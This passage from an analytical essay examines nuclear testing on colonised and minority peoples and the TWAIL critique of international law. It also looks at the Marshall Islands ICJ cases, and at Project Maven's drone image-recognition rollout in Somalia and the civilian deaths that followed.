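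### France in Polynesia

French officials justified testing in Polynesia by saying that few people lived there. Le Gac and Reid Arbelot give its population density at the time as 0.02 people per square kilometre, compared with 4.7 in Algeria and 86 in mainland France. The Polynesian figure makes sense only if it includes the ocean. On land the density was above 20, several times Algeria's. The number of people living near the explosions is a fairer measure, and by that measure the site was remote. According to *Genetic factors for differentiated thyroid cancer in French Polynesia*, only about 500 people lived permanently within 500 kilometres of the two test atolls, Moruroa and Fangataufa.

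People lived on Tureia, an atoll 118 kilometres away, throughout the 30 years of testing. Polynesians were French citizens and elected a deputy to Paris, which gave them more formal power than the Marshallese had, but this did not get them warnings. Fallout from the first test, on 2 July 1966, took more than ten hours to reach the Gambier Islands. The authorities evacuated a visiting French minister before it arrived but did not alert the residents. A naval doctor who came to take samples wrote that it might be necessary to play down the true figures so as not to lose the population's trust. A former sailor on the doctor's ship told the inquiry that officers had threatened the crew with prison if they talked. The army had shipped in iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid, but never handed them out because it feared panic or claims.

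In July 1974 the cloud from a test called Centaure rose to 5,200 metres instead of the expected 8,500, and within two days the wind carried it to Tahiti, where most Polynesians lived. Again nobody warned the population. Officials of the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, have since explained that they weighed an uncertain radiation risk against social unrest they considered certain, and chose to keep quiet.

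#### How large were the doses?

From 2018 France's compensation committee, CIVEN, rejected claimants whose dose it put below one millisievert in every year. For ordinary residents, it used dose tables that the CEA, which had designed the bombs, drew up in 2006. Those tables put about 11,000 Polynesians above the threshold. *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2021) recalculated the doses from military documents declassified in 2013 and put the number at about 110,000, or 90 percent of the population at the time.

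Most of the gap comes from the Centaure test. The CEA used one day's fallout at a station on Tahiti, 2.5 million becquerels per square metre, although the total over several days was 3.4 million. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) It also assumed that the area around Papeete, the capital, received 13 percent of the station's level, although the original 1974 map gave a range of 10 to 30 percent. Using the higher total and the top of that range roughly triples the dose from the air and the ground. With food and water included, the estimate for an adult in Papeete rises from 0.45 to 0.94 millisieverts, with an upper bound of 1.10.

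The central estimate for adults is therefore still just under the threshold. Eligibility grows tenfold because the margin of error extends above the threshold for the some 80,000 people who lived around Papeete. This does not mean that doses were ten times higher than France had admitted. Giving claimants the benefit of the doubt is still reasonable, since the law required CIVEN to show that a person's dose was below the threshold. The corrections are larger for the outer islands. Philippe and colleagues put the highest dose to a small child from the 1966 fallout on the Gambier Islands at 24.6 millisieverts instead of 9.4, mainly because families drank rainwater from their own cisterns.

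CIVEN defended the CEA's tables by saying that experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency had validated them, but those experts had reviewed only the method and assumed that the French data and calculations were correct. The health evidence gives France some support. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* compared 395 people who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not and found no clear link between dose and disease. Its models attributed 2.3 percent of the lifetime risk of the cancer to the tests. Widespread exposure is consistent with few extra cancers because the doses were mostly low, a small fraction of those on Rongelap.

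#### Compensation and the new law

France's first dedicated compensation law, passed in 2010, presumed that the tests had caused a claimant's cancer if the person had been in a listed place at a listed time, but let officials reject the claim if the risk was "negligible". Up to 2017, they rejected 97 percent of claims and paid 31. Parliament then abolished the exception. Five of the eight members of CIVEN, the compensation committee, resigned, and in 2018 the reconstituted committee introduced the one-millisievert threshold without any basis in law. Parliament wrote it into the statute at the end of that year. In 2024, according to CIVEN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025), the committee decided 575 claims, recognised 169 people as victims, and rejected 243 claims because of the threshold.

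By the end of 2025, France had paid €108 million in compensation on 1,538 nuclear test claims, an average of about €70,000 each, according to the Sénat's *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026). French Polynesia's social security fund paid for most of the islanders' cancer care out of local contributions.

On 1 December 2026 the National Assembly gave final approval to a bill by Le Gac and Reid Arbelot that rewrites the 2010 compensation law. Both chambers had passed earlier versions unanimously, but LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) reports that the government tried and failed to change the text substantially on the last day. The law abolishes the dose threshold and reopens rejected claims, but tightens the residence rules in Polynesia, according to Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026). Spouses and children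 can claim for their own losses, and the state must repay the Polynesian fund. The campaign group ICAN France, in LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026), expects nearly 15,000 more people to qualify. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) gives a possible cost of €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years.

Algerians probably stand to gain much less than Polynesians. The version the Senate passed in May, *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition* (Sénat, 2026), covered all of French Polynesia for the years of atmospheric testing, but in Algeria only the test centres and the zones around them. By 2021 CIVEN had reportedly compensated only one resident of Algeria. Reid Arbelot represents French Polynesia in the Assembly, where Algeria has had no deputies since 1962. American downwinders likewise had representation in Congress,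 which the Marshallese lacked.

### The Soviet Union in Kazakhstan and the Arctic

The Soviet government decided in August 1947 to build its first test site on the steppe west of the city of Semipalatinsk, now Semey. Kazakh herders and villagers lived around the site, though Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the bomb project, reportedly described the area as uninhabited. The city, with more than 100,000 people, was about 150 kilometres away. *Assessment of Health Status in Populations* estimates that more than one million people were exposed over four decades.

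Soviet authorities gave villagers no warning of the first test, in August 1949. Fallout crossed the village of Dolon, where researchers later used evidence that included traces of radiation in old bricks to estimate an outdoor dose of roughly half a gray. In 1957 the government opened a clinic in Semipalatinsk to study radiation effects, but called it an anti-brucellosis dispensary, after a disease people catch from livestock. Patients did not know what the doctors were looking for. Independent researchers could not start work until the early 1990s. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality* reports that the risk of dying of cancer rose by 0.9 percent for every 10 millisieverts, and that the excess deaths occurred mainly between 1949 and 1979. If that trend holds at Dolon's dose, the risk there was about 50 percent higher than normal.

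Like the United States, the Soviet Union chose a remote site for its largest bombs. It tested them on the Russian Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, including the biggest ever exploded, a 50-megaton bomb, in 1961. The atmospheric tests there had a combined yield of about 240 megatons, compared with about 7 at Semipalatinsk. Before testing began, the government moved about a hundred families, many of them indigenous Nenets, to the mainland. Reindeer herders across the Arctic then absorbed far more caesium than city dwellers, because lichen collects fallout, reindeer eat the lichen and the herders eat the reindeer.

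The Soviet Union collapsed before it had compensated anyone at Semipalatinsk. Kazakhstan passed a compensation law in 1992, but the one-off payments were small and soon lost value to inflation. Russia pays benefits to people in its Altai region, which lay downwind of the same site, but not to people in Kazakhstan. The displaced Nenets appear to have no comparable scheme.

### China in Xinjiang

Chinese surveyors first chose a site near Dunhuang, in Gansu province. The general in charge, Zhang Yunyu, judged it too close to the town, so the army moved west to the desert around Lop Nur, in Xinjiang. Uyghur, Mongol and Kazakh herders used the edges of this desert, and the wind usually carried fallout east, towards Gansu and the rest of China.

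China's government celebrated its first bomb in October 1964 but published nothing about fallout for the people downwind. Estimates of their exposure differ too widely to average. Chinese researchers have reported outdoor doses of around 0.1 millisieverts or less in towns 400 to 800 kilometres away. The Japanese physicist Jun Takada claimed in 2009 that radiation from the tests had killed about 190,000 people. His figure is unreliable because he extrapolated from Soviet data without measurements from the area, but the official estimates do not cover the herders closest to the site. China began paying subsidies to its test veterans in the 2000s but has announced no scheme for civilians.

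In 2023 the UN General Assembly called for help for the victims of nuclear testing everywhere. Britain, France and Russia voted against.

### Would distance alone have chosen these places?

Distance from people could by itself explain the choice of Malden, the Monte Bello Islands off Australia (where Britain exploded its first bomb), Novaya Zemlya and probably Lop Nur. The Sahara is also among the emptiest places on Earth, and France has nowhere like it in Europe.

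The Soviet Union had far emptier land in Siberia than the steppe at Semipalatinsk, but Semipalatinsk had a river, a railway nearby and a city to supply it, and Moscow was in a hurry. The Kermadec Islands show more clearly how political power affected the choice of site. They had fewer residents than Kiritimati, and Britain would have used them if New Zealand had not been able to refuse. In 1960 the French government planned an underground test site in an old mine at Argentella, in Corsica, but dropped the plan after Corsicans protested. It opened the tunnels at In Ekker, in the Hoggar, the following year. The Hoggar has far fewer people than Corsica, which also favoured the move, but the government had first chosen Corsica despite its larger population.

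Remoteness also does not explain how states treated the few people who lived nearby. France evacuated a minister from the Gambier Islands but did not warn the residents, though warning them would have been no harder.

The Soviet and Chinese tests show that states also imposed this risk on people within their own borders. Kazakhs were Soviet citizens with the same vote as Muscovites, but that vote gave both groups almost no influence. Ethnic marginality does not fully explain who was exposed, because fallout from Semipalatinsk also reached Russians in Altai, and in 1954 the army exploded a nuclear bomb over Totskoye, in Russia proper, during an exercise with about 45,000 of its own soldiers. Almost nobody could object under the dictatorship, so being an ethnic Russian there gave less protection than being a voter in New Zealand.

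### How protest moved and ended the tests

Outrage at the American Bravo test of 1954 led India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, to call for a ban. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to test only underground, but France and China did not. Opposition in Australia was weak while the British tested there, because the government kept much of the programme secret and newspapers censored themselves.

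Polynesians protested against the French tests but could not make the French government listen on their own. Neighbouring states, which were independent, had more success. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and New Zealand sent a warship towards Moruroa with a cabinet minister on board. In Fiji, churches backed a movement called Against Testing on Mururoa. France moved its tests underground after 1974, which ended the large-scale fallout, but it carried out another 147 tests. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, killing a photographer. President Mitterrand suspended testing in 1992 and President Chirac resumed it in 1995. After boycotts and protests across the Pacific, France stopped for good in January 1996.

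After underground tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas in February 1989, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, which collected more than a million signatures against testing. Moscow cancelled 11 of the 18 tests it had planned there for that year. The last test took place in October 1989, and Kazakhstan's president closed the site in August 1991, before the country became independent. In Xinjiang, Uyghur students marched against the Lop Nur tests in December 1985, but China went on testing there until July 1996. Kazakhs and Uyghurs were both minorities in communist states, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms allowed Kazakhs to organise, publish and stand for election, while Uyghurs had no comparable freedom.

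## The TWAIL explanation and its critics

New Zealand could refuse Britain a site for its hydrogen bomb tests because it was a sovereign state, but the plantation workers on Kiritimati lived under British rule and could not. Scholars in the Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) movement argue that international law itself is much of the reason some peoples came to have that right of refusal and others did not.

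### Where TWAIL came from

In 1955, leaders of Asian and African states met at Bandung, Indonesia, to discuss a world order without colonies. Over the next two decades, lawyers from newly independent states, such as Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria and T. O. Elias of Nigeria, tried to reform international law from within. Their largest project was the New International Economic Order, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974. It called for poor states to have full control over their natural resources and fairer terms of trade. Western governments opposed it, and the debt crisis of the 1980s left poor states too weak to press for it.

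By the 1990s the law was moving the other way. The legal scholar Antony Anghie illustrates the change with a prawn farm in Sri Lanka, which lay in ruins after a 1987 army operation against Tamil separatists. A Hong Kong company with a stake in the farm took Sri Lanka to arbitration under an investment treaty and won $460,000 in 1990. Thousands of similar treaties followed. They typically let a foreign investor sue a government, but give the government no matching right and local people harmed in the same events no claim.

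TWAIL took its name from a conference at Harvard Law School in March 1997. Its members call the lawyers of the Bandung era "TWAIL I" and themselves "TWAIL II". The older generation put its hopes in the newly independent states. The younger generation had seen some of those states turn on their own minorities, and instead studied how international law affects peasants, workers, women and indigenous peoples. James Gathii, a member of the network, estimates that it has produced more than 400 articles, books and chapters since 1997.

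### Sovereignty and the colonial encounter

Anghie argues that European lawyers developed much of the doctrine of sovereignty while deciding what they could do to non-Europeans. The usual history holds instead that European states worked out sovereignty among themselves, with the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 as the landmark, and that decolonisation later extended it to everyone else.

His earliest example is Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian who lectured on the conquest of the Americas in the 1530s. Vitoria denied that the pope could give the Americas to Spain, and he accepted that the inhabitants owned their land and governed themselves. But he also held that a universal law entitled Spaniards to travel, trade and preach there. Because he recognised the inhabitants as subject to this law, he treated their ordinary resistance as an offence, for which Spain could lawfully make war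 on them and take their land.

Anghie uses the term "dynamic of difference" for the recurring pattern in which lawyers identify a gap between European and other peoples, devise ways to close it, and never declare it closed. Nineteenth-century jurists described the gap as one of civilisation and treated only "civilised" states as full members of the legal order. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the supervision of the victors, saying that their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". The UN trusteeship system, under which the United States governed the Marshall Islands, replaced the League's system.

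Some historians object that Anghie reads Vitoria, a sixteenth-century theologian, through modern concerns. Anne Orford, an international lawyer, replies that lawyers always take old texts out of their time, since that is how precedent works. The dispute matters little for the nuclear cases, because the trusteeship agreement is much more direct evidence than Vitoria's lectures.

Makau Mutua, a Kenyan-born law professor, wrote the movement's best-known statement in 2000. He called international law "a predatory system" that keeps the Third World below the West and makes the West's plunder of it look lawful. He said TWAIL should expose how the law supports that hierarchy, design a fairer law, and help end the conditions that keep the Third World poor.

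B. S. Chimni, an Indian scholar in the Marxist tradition, puts more weight on class and economic institutions. He argued in the 1990s that the World Trade Organization extended international surveillance to economic policies that governments had always treated as their own business. The proposals in his 2006 manifesto include making multinational companies answerable for harm and treating control over natural resources as a right of peoples rather than governments.

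### From legal status to harm

Combined, these arguments give a mechanism with four steps:

1. Lawyers and governments class a people as less than fully sovereign, for example as uncivilised, unready for self-rule or unable to control its own territory.
2. That status lets an outside power do things there that it could not do in a state it treated as an equal.
3. The outside power describes the harm as necessary for security, or as help for the people harmed.
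4. When those people seek redress, courts and treaties turn them away before anyone rules on the harm.

The Marshall Islands fit the TWAIL explanation closely. The United States held them as a "strategic" trust territory, asked the people of Bikini to leave "for the good of mankind", and later closed its courts to their claims by treaty. In Australia, a domestic doctrine had a similar effect. Until the High Court rejected the doctrine in 1992, Australian law treated the continent as land that nobody had owned before the British came, so the government that offered Maralinga to Britain recognised no owners whose permission it needed.

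The explanation fits Semipalatinsk much less well. International law treated Kazakhstan as an ordinary part of the Soviet Union, and Soviet planners did not need a theory of unequal sovereignty to test bombs there. A government that can ignore its own citizens can skip all four steps, so the mechanism is not the only route to this kind of harm.

A modern version of the first step is the doctrine that a state may use force against an armed group on another state's territory, without that state's consent, if that state is "unable or unwilling" to suppress the group. The United States relied on it to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria from 2014. TWAIL writers such as Ntina Tzouvala see the doctrine as a revival of the old standard of civilisation, because the attacking state decides whether the other government is competent. Supporters correctly reply that Islamic State held Syrian territory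 and launched attacks from it, but that doesn't settle who should judge a government's competence, or what care the attacker owes the people who live there.

### The Marshall Islands at the International Court of Justice

The fourth step can be tested against a court record. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states. It argued that the nine had failed in a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes this duty on its members, and the Marshall Islands held that customary law imposes it on all states. It asked the Court to declare a breach and order compliance within one year, according to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017). It did not ask for compensation for the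 American tests.

The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted its jurisdiction in advance. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* lists the six states that had not accepted it and did not agree to be sued: China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States, which had tested its bombs on the islands, therefore never had to answer the claim before the court.

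On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed the other three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the duty. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, decided it with a casting vote. They voted nine to seven against jurisdiction in the Indian and Pakistani cases.

The Court's reason was that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed the case. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), a dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two statements. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged nuclear states at the UN to intensify their efforts towards disarmament, which the judges read as encouragement rather than accusation. In February 2014 its representative told a conference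 in Nayarit, Mexico, that nuclear states were failing to meet their legal obligations. The judges discounted this statement because Britain had not attended and the speaker had not singled out British conduct. They also refused to treat the two sides' arguments in the case as creating a dispute. They acknowledged that the suffering caused by the nuclear tests gave the Marshall Islands "special reasons for concern", but held that it still had to meet the conditions for jurisdiction.

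All six judges from nuclear-armed states (Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States) voted to dismiss the British case. The other two votes to dismiss came from the Japanese and Italian judges, whose countries rely on American nuclear protection. If the eight-to-eight split were random, all six would vote to dismiss about once in 290 times. The National Interest's *Nuclear Appeasement at the International Court of Justice* suggests the make-up of the majority may help explain the result. The votes do not prove bias, though. Abraham said he had expressed reservations about the recent precedents on disputes when the Court established them, but now considered himself bound by them. Two judges from American allies, Australia and Slovakia, found that a dispute did exist.

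Galindo argues in *On Form, Substance, and Equality Between States* that the awareness test weighs most on weaker states, because many of them use the UN General Assembly as their main political forum and the Court gave votes there little weight. Galindo, a legal adviser to Brazil's foreign ministry, is also surprised that TWAIL scholars had paid so little attention to the ICJ's procedure. But the test was easy to pass. Bedjaoui, by then sitting as a judge appointed for the case, pointed out in dissent that the Marshall Islands could file again after sending a diplomatic note of a few lines. He also warned that the decision might encourage Britain to withdraw its consent to the Court's jurisdiction. In February 2017 Britain did so in part, by excluding disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also took part.

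Davis (2016), in *Marshall Islands' Disarmament Cases Backfire*, takes the opposite view, calling the litigation a media ploy with almost no legal merit. She stresses that Article VI requires only good-faith negotiation, and that the Marshall Islands had passed up chances to raise the matter in bilateral talks. She also thinks the cases would have failed anyway under the *Monetary Gold* principle, by which the Court declines to judge one state if it must first judge another that is absent. Judge Peter Tomka of Slovakia voted to stop the case against Britain on that ground, although he found that a dispute existed. A parallel Marshallese suit in the United States failed in 2017, when a federal appeals court ruled that disarmament was not a matter for judges.

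Two older cases help to show what closed the door. Alvarez-Jimenez compares the 2016 decision with 1974, when the Court declined to rule on French atmospheric tests in the Pacific because France had publicly promised to stop them. The applicants then were Australia and New Zealand, two rich states, so avoiding a ruling against a nuclear power is not something the Court does only to former colonies. (Australia and New Zealand did at least get the promise.)

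Nauru is the stronger counterexample. Australia had governed this Pacific island as a trust territory on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, and phosphate mining had stripped much of it bare. Nauru sued Australia in 1989. In 1992 the Court agreed to hear the case even though Britain and New Zealand were absent, and in 1993 Australia settled for A$107 million. Nauru was smaller than the Marshall Islands and had a similar legal past, but Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction and the United States had not. The fourth step therefore depends mostly on whether the powerful state has accepted jurisdiction, and powerful states are freer to refuse.

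### TWAIL and decolonial writing on AI

Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) apply the theory to AI in *TWAILing AI Governance*. They argue that governments and companies in a few powerful states write the main rules and ethical principles, and that African states then adopt norms they had little part in making. Those norms focus on privacy and transparency and give less attention to questions that matter more in poorer countries, such as who controls data and how AI firms treat their contract workers.

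Their economic argument has three parts. Firms improve their models with data collected from Africans and give little in return. Investment treaties and intellectual-property rules discourage governments from regulating those firms. And the industry sends its most unpleasant work to poor countries, where workers such as the content moderators in Kenya who screen violent material get low pay and little psychological support.

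Effoduh and Mudeyi give the example of Free Basics, Facebook's offer of free access to a limited set of websites, which they describe as a data-harvesting operation that exploited weak regulation in Africa. India's telecoms regulator blocked the service in 2016 because it favoured some websites over others. India is also a former colony, so colonial history alone does not prevent a country from refusing a product. India was probably able to refuse because it had a large market and a strong regulator.

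Effoduh and Mudeyi also say that the Global South has become a testing ground for experimental AI with minimal safeguards. They give less detail on testing than on data and labour, and the claim needs more support than they offer. In its deliberate form, the claim is that a company chooses a country because its rules are weak, which is the "ethics dumping" that *Decolonial AI* describes. Proving this requires records of why the company chose that country. In its structural form, the claim is that nobody plans an experiment, but weak rules make it easy to sell an unfinished system and hard to complain about it. TWAIL supports the structural form better because its mechanism depends on what the law permits, not on anyone's motives.

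Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, turn the complaint into a legal standard with four tests of whether a country has a fair place in the AI economy: its share of the benefits, its share of the costs, its voice in technical standards, and whether it is gaining the capacity to build AI itself. Africa has about 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of global data-centre capacity, and about 600 million Africans lacked electricity in 2022.

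Effoduh and colleagues derive the tests from the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty that commits its members to international cooperation and recognises everyone's right to share in scientific progress. On their reading, helping poorer countries into the AI economy is a duty rather than charity. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the duty does not bind the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. Rich states that did ratify it generally deny that it obliges them to transfer resources.

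The four tests also leave out consent and remedy, which both matter for deployment risk. A voice in technical standards belongs to governments and experts, so it does not show whether the people whom a system scores or watches agreed to it. A country could pass all four tests by building its own data centres and still use untested software on its refugees.

### Objections and replies

Naz Modirzadeh, who teaches international law at Harvard, accepts TWAIL's account of how the law served empire, but she complains that the movement promised political change and has produced mostly scholarship. Mainstream lawyers have written at length to justify force by appeal to humanitarian intervention, expansive readings of self-defence and robust peacekeeping. TWAIL writers expose the hypocrisy in this work, but she says they have written almost nothing about when people in the Global South may lawfully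 fight. They claim inspiration from anti-colonial thinkers such as Frantz Fanon, who defended armed struggle, yet they have not seriously engaged with present-day armed groups that call themselves anti-imperialist, such as the Houthis in Yemen. Modirzadeh does not endorse such groups. She asks TWAIL writers either to develop a law of armed resistance or to defend non-violence openly.

The older generation did have an answer to the question of when force is lawful. In the 1970s, Third World states helped win a rule in the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that treats wars against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts, which gives their fighters more legal protection. Among the younger generation, Chimni has argued for non-violence, although Modirzadeh finds no sign that the movement as a whole has adopted his view. In a partial reply,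 Anghie, Chimni and colleagues' introduction to a research handbook on TWAIL describes it as essentially a scholarly enterprise, but one whose members have used UN posts to protest against the war in Gaza. This answers the charge of silence about particular wars but still leaves open when force is lawful. The gap matters for military AI because a theory that cannot tell a lawful defender from an unlawful attacker is of little use for analysing Ukraine, where an invaded country itself chose to use immature weapons.

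TWAIL writers say that colonialism built international law and that the law still perpetuates inequality, but they also present it as a means of liberation. In *TRAIL-ing TWAIL* (2015), John Haskell calls this a "curious paradox" and draws on post-Marxist thought to look for blind spots behind it. If the problem lies in the law's foundations, it is unclear why better arguments inside the system should help.

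TWAIL's defenders reply that Third World lawyers can use international law tactically without trusting it. The Egyptian jurist Georges Abi-Saab compared this work to operating "behind enemy lines". This seems reasonable, since people can use a tool that others designed against them, as Nauru did. But it gives up part of Mutua's claim, because international law cannot be predatory in every part if a former trust territory can win a large settlement through the ICJ. The useful question is which rules work against weak peoples.

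Other critics say that the term "Third World" hides elites and regional powers that cause harm themselves. In the Marshall Islands' cases, for example, two of the three respondents were India and Pakistan, both former colonies with nuclear weapons. The Chinese and Indian judges voted with the nuclear powers. China took part in the Bandung conference and exploded its first nuclear bomb in Xinjiang nine years later. Srinivas Burra, an Indian scholar, makes a related criticism about caste, arguing that TWAIL's focus on Western dominance obscures some Third World voices. Modirzadeh adds that the movement consists largely of scholars living in the West who rarely show whose "voices" they represent.

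Anghie and colleagues accept that most of the prominent TWAIL work comes from scholars trained or based in the North. They deny that TWAIL claims to represent the Third World, which they describe as a project rather than a place. TWAIL II also made the violence of post-colonial states one of its main subjects, so the charge of ignoring local elites is unfair to much of the scholarship. But if the Third World is a project that includes anyone anywhere whom a powerful actor has dispossessed, then it bears the risk by definition.

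That leads to the charge that the theory can't be proven wrong. A TWAIL writer can cite a court's rejection of a poor state's claim as evidence of bias, and can explain a ruling in the state's favor as the system protecting its legitimacy. Defenders could reply that TWAIL is a way of reading law, like feminism or legal realism, and that nobody expects those to yield predictions. That is fair for a reading of Vitoria, but the claim that poorer countries serve as testing grounds is factual and has to be checked against evidence.

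### Predictions about AI

A useful prediction must differ from what one would expect if wealth or military strength alone decided who gets hurt. TWAIL's distinctive idea is that legal status matters too, and the mechanism then implies four things about AI:

- **Place.** Operators should use a system with fewer checks where another state's sovereignty is weak or suspended, such as under occupation or where they call a government "unable or unwilling", than in an equally poor country with full sovereignty. If poverty or the intensity of fighting explains the difference in checks, the legal part of the theory adds nothing.
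- **Error.** The same army or agency should accept more mistakes against foreigners without recourse than against its own citizens.
- **Origin.** Western states and firms should figure most heavily among those who impose the risk. If Chinese, Turkish, Israeli or Gulf suppliers, or governments acting against their own citizens, do the same just as often, power explains the harm better than the history of Western empire does.
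- **Redress.** Claims by people harmed abroad should fail mostly on consent, immunity or jurisdiction, before a court looks at the facts. Regular rulings on the merits would count against this, as would payments close to what citizens get for similar harm. (Kenyan courts have already let content moderators sue Meta, Facebook's owner, in Nairobi.)

The third step of the mechanism, in which the outside power describes harm as necessary or humanitarian, yields no useful prediction, because governments describe nearly every use of force and surveillance programme that way, including those aimed at their own voters.

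## Project Maven in Somalia, Iraq and Syria, 2017 to 2024

If power shapes who bears the risk of immature AI, we would expect an army to use the same software with fewer checks where mistakes do the army less harm. The American programme Project Maven allows a rough comparison because its staff used one family of image-recognition models in several wars at about the same time.

### What Maven did

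By 2016 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people staring at drone video all day and still missing a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, spent years researching the programme for her 2026 book, *Project Maven*, the source of most of what the public knows about Maven's early use.

The idea for Project Maven came from Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, recounts how a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain kind of object appeared. The deputy secretary of defence, Robert Work, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the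 end of the year. The long-term worry was a war with China. Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, called it a pilot project that would spread AI through the rest of the department (Allen, 2017).

A model of this kind treats each video frame as a separate picture. It marks regions that resemble the people or vehicles in its training examples and scores each one, and the operator sees only the marks that score above a threshold. A low threshold shows the operator more real people, but also more rocks and bushes mistaken for them. The early marks flickered because the model would find a truck in one frame and lose it in the next. Maven's staff also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering them with a blob that could hide a weapon on their shoulder.

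The models did not judge whether a person was a fighter, and they did not fire anything. Analysts and commanders did both.

### "More of a free-for-all"

The team installed its first models in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia. American special forces there were helping the Somali government fight al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Somalis had thus unknowingly supplied the training examples before the models were deployed in their country.

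Manson gave two reasons for choosing Somalia in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The first was that the armed services were resisting the project, so its staff relied on people they already knew, and one of them knew a commander in Somalia. The second was that a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Manson adds in the book that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high".

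These remarks are unusually direct evidence of motive. They do not show that anyone at Maven valued Somali lives less, since "operational risks" probably meant risks to the mission and to the programme's reputation. But a failure in Somalia would have caused little controversy because few people with influence in Washington were watching, which reflects an imbalance of power.

A participant in American drone strikes, speaking anonymously to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, described a similar gap in the rules for strikes themselves. Before firing, a team had to satisfy a series of conditions, or "wickets", such as the absence of civilians. It normally needed five in Afghanistan and fewer in Africa. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the rules were looser in Somalia because the country got less attention. The legal status that TWAIL scholars stress is a less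 likely explanation, because Somalia and Afghanistan both had recognised governments that accepted American help.

Somalis were among the first people exposed to Maven's models, but they did not go through a long trial that made the software safe for others. Shabibi, relying on Manson, dates the models' arrival in Iraq and Syria to the same month as in Somalia. During 2018 the programme grew to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

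The software barely worked. The operators at Baledogle found it useless and disconnected it. "It may as well have been in a closet," Manson writes. Maven then sent a contractor who understood drone analysis to work beside them and adjust the display, and they gradually started using it again. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, which won over some sceptics. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong.

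### From Google to Palantir

Cukor first wanted DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, but could not get a reply. Google's cloud business, which was looking for customers, took the work. The contract called for detection algorithms and a display that Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war". In 2018 Google employees discovered it and protested, and the company decided not to renew it.

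The protest did little beyond changing the supplier. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work. Unlike Google's staff, who could refuse to build the system, the people under the drones did not know it existed and had no way to refuse it.

Cukor turned to Palantir, whose data software he had helped bring to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011. Several organisations built trial Maven displays, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and Palantir's won. It became the Maven Smart System, which shows drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and the algorithms' detections on one map. An operator can select a point on the map and pass on its coordinates. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for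 targeting in 2020. American forces used it alongside a language model against Iran in 2026, but in Somalia "Maven" mainly meant the detection models.

### Counting deaths in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, and the American news site The Intercept published an analysis of what followed Maven's arrival. Their article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the article's main figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

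| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose by 54. At the old rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

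That higher toll, up by about a third, is the part that would suggest worse targeting, but it rests on small numbers. One strike in seven is about nine strikes, and one in five is about 31. A gap of that size would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the danger of each strike had not changed.

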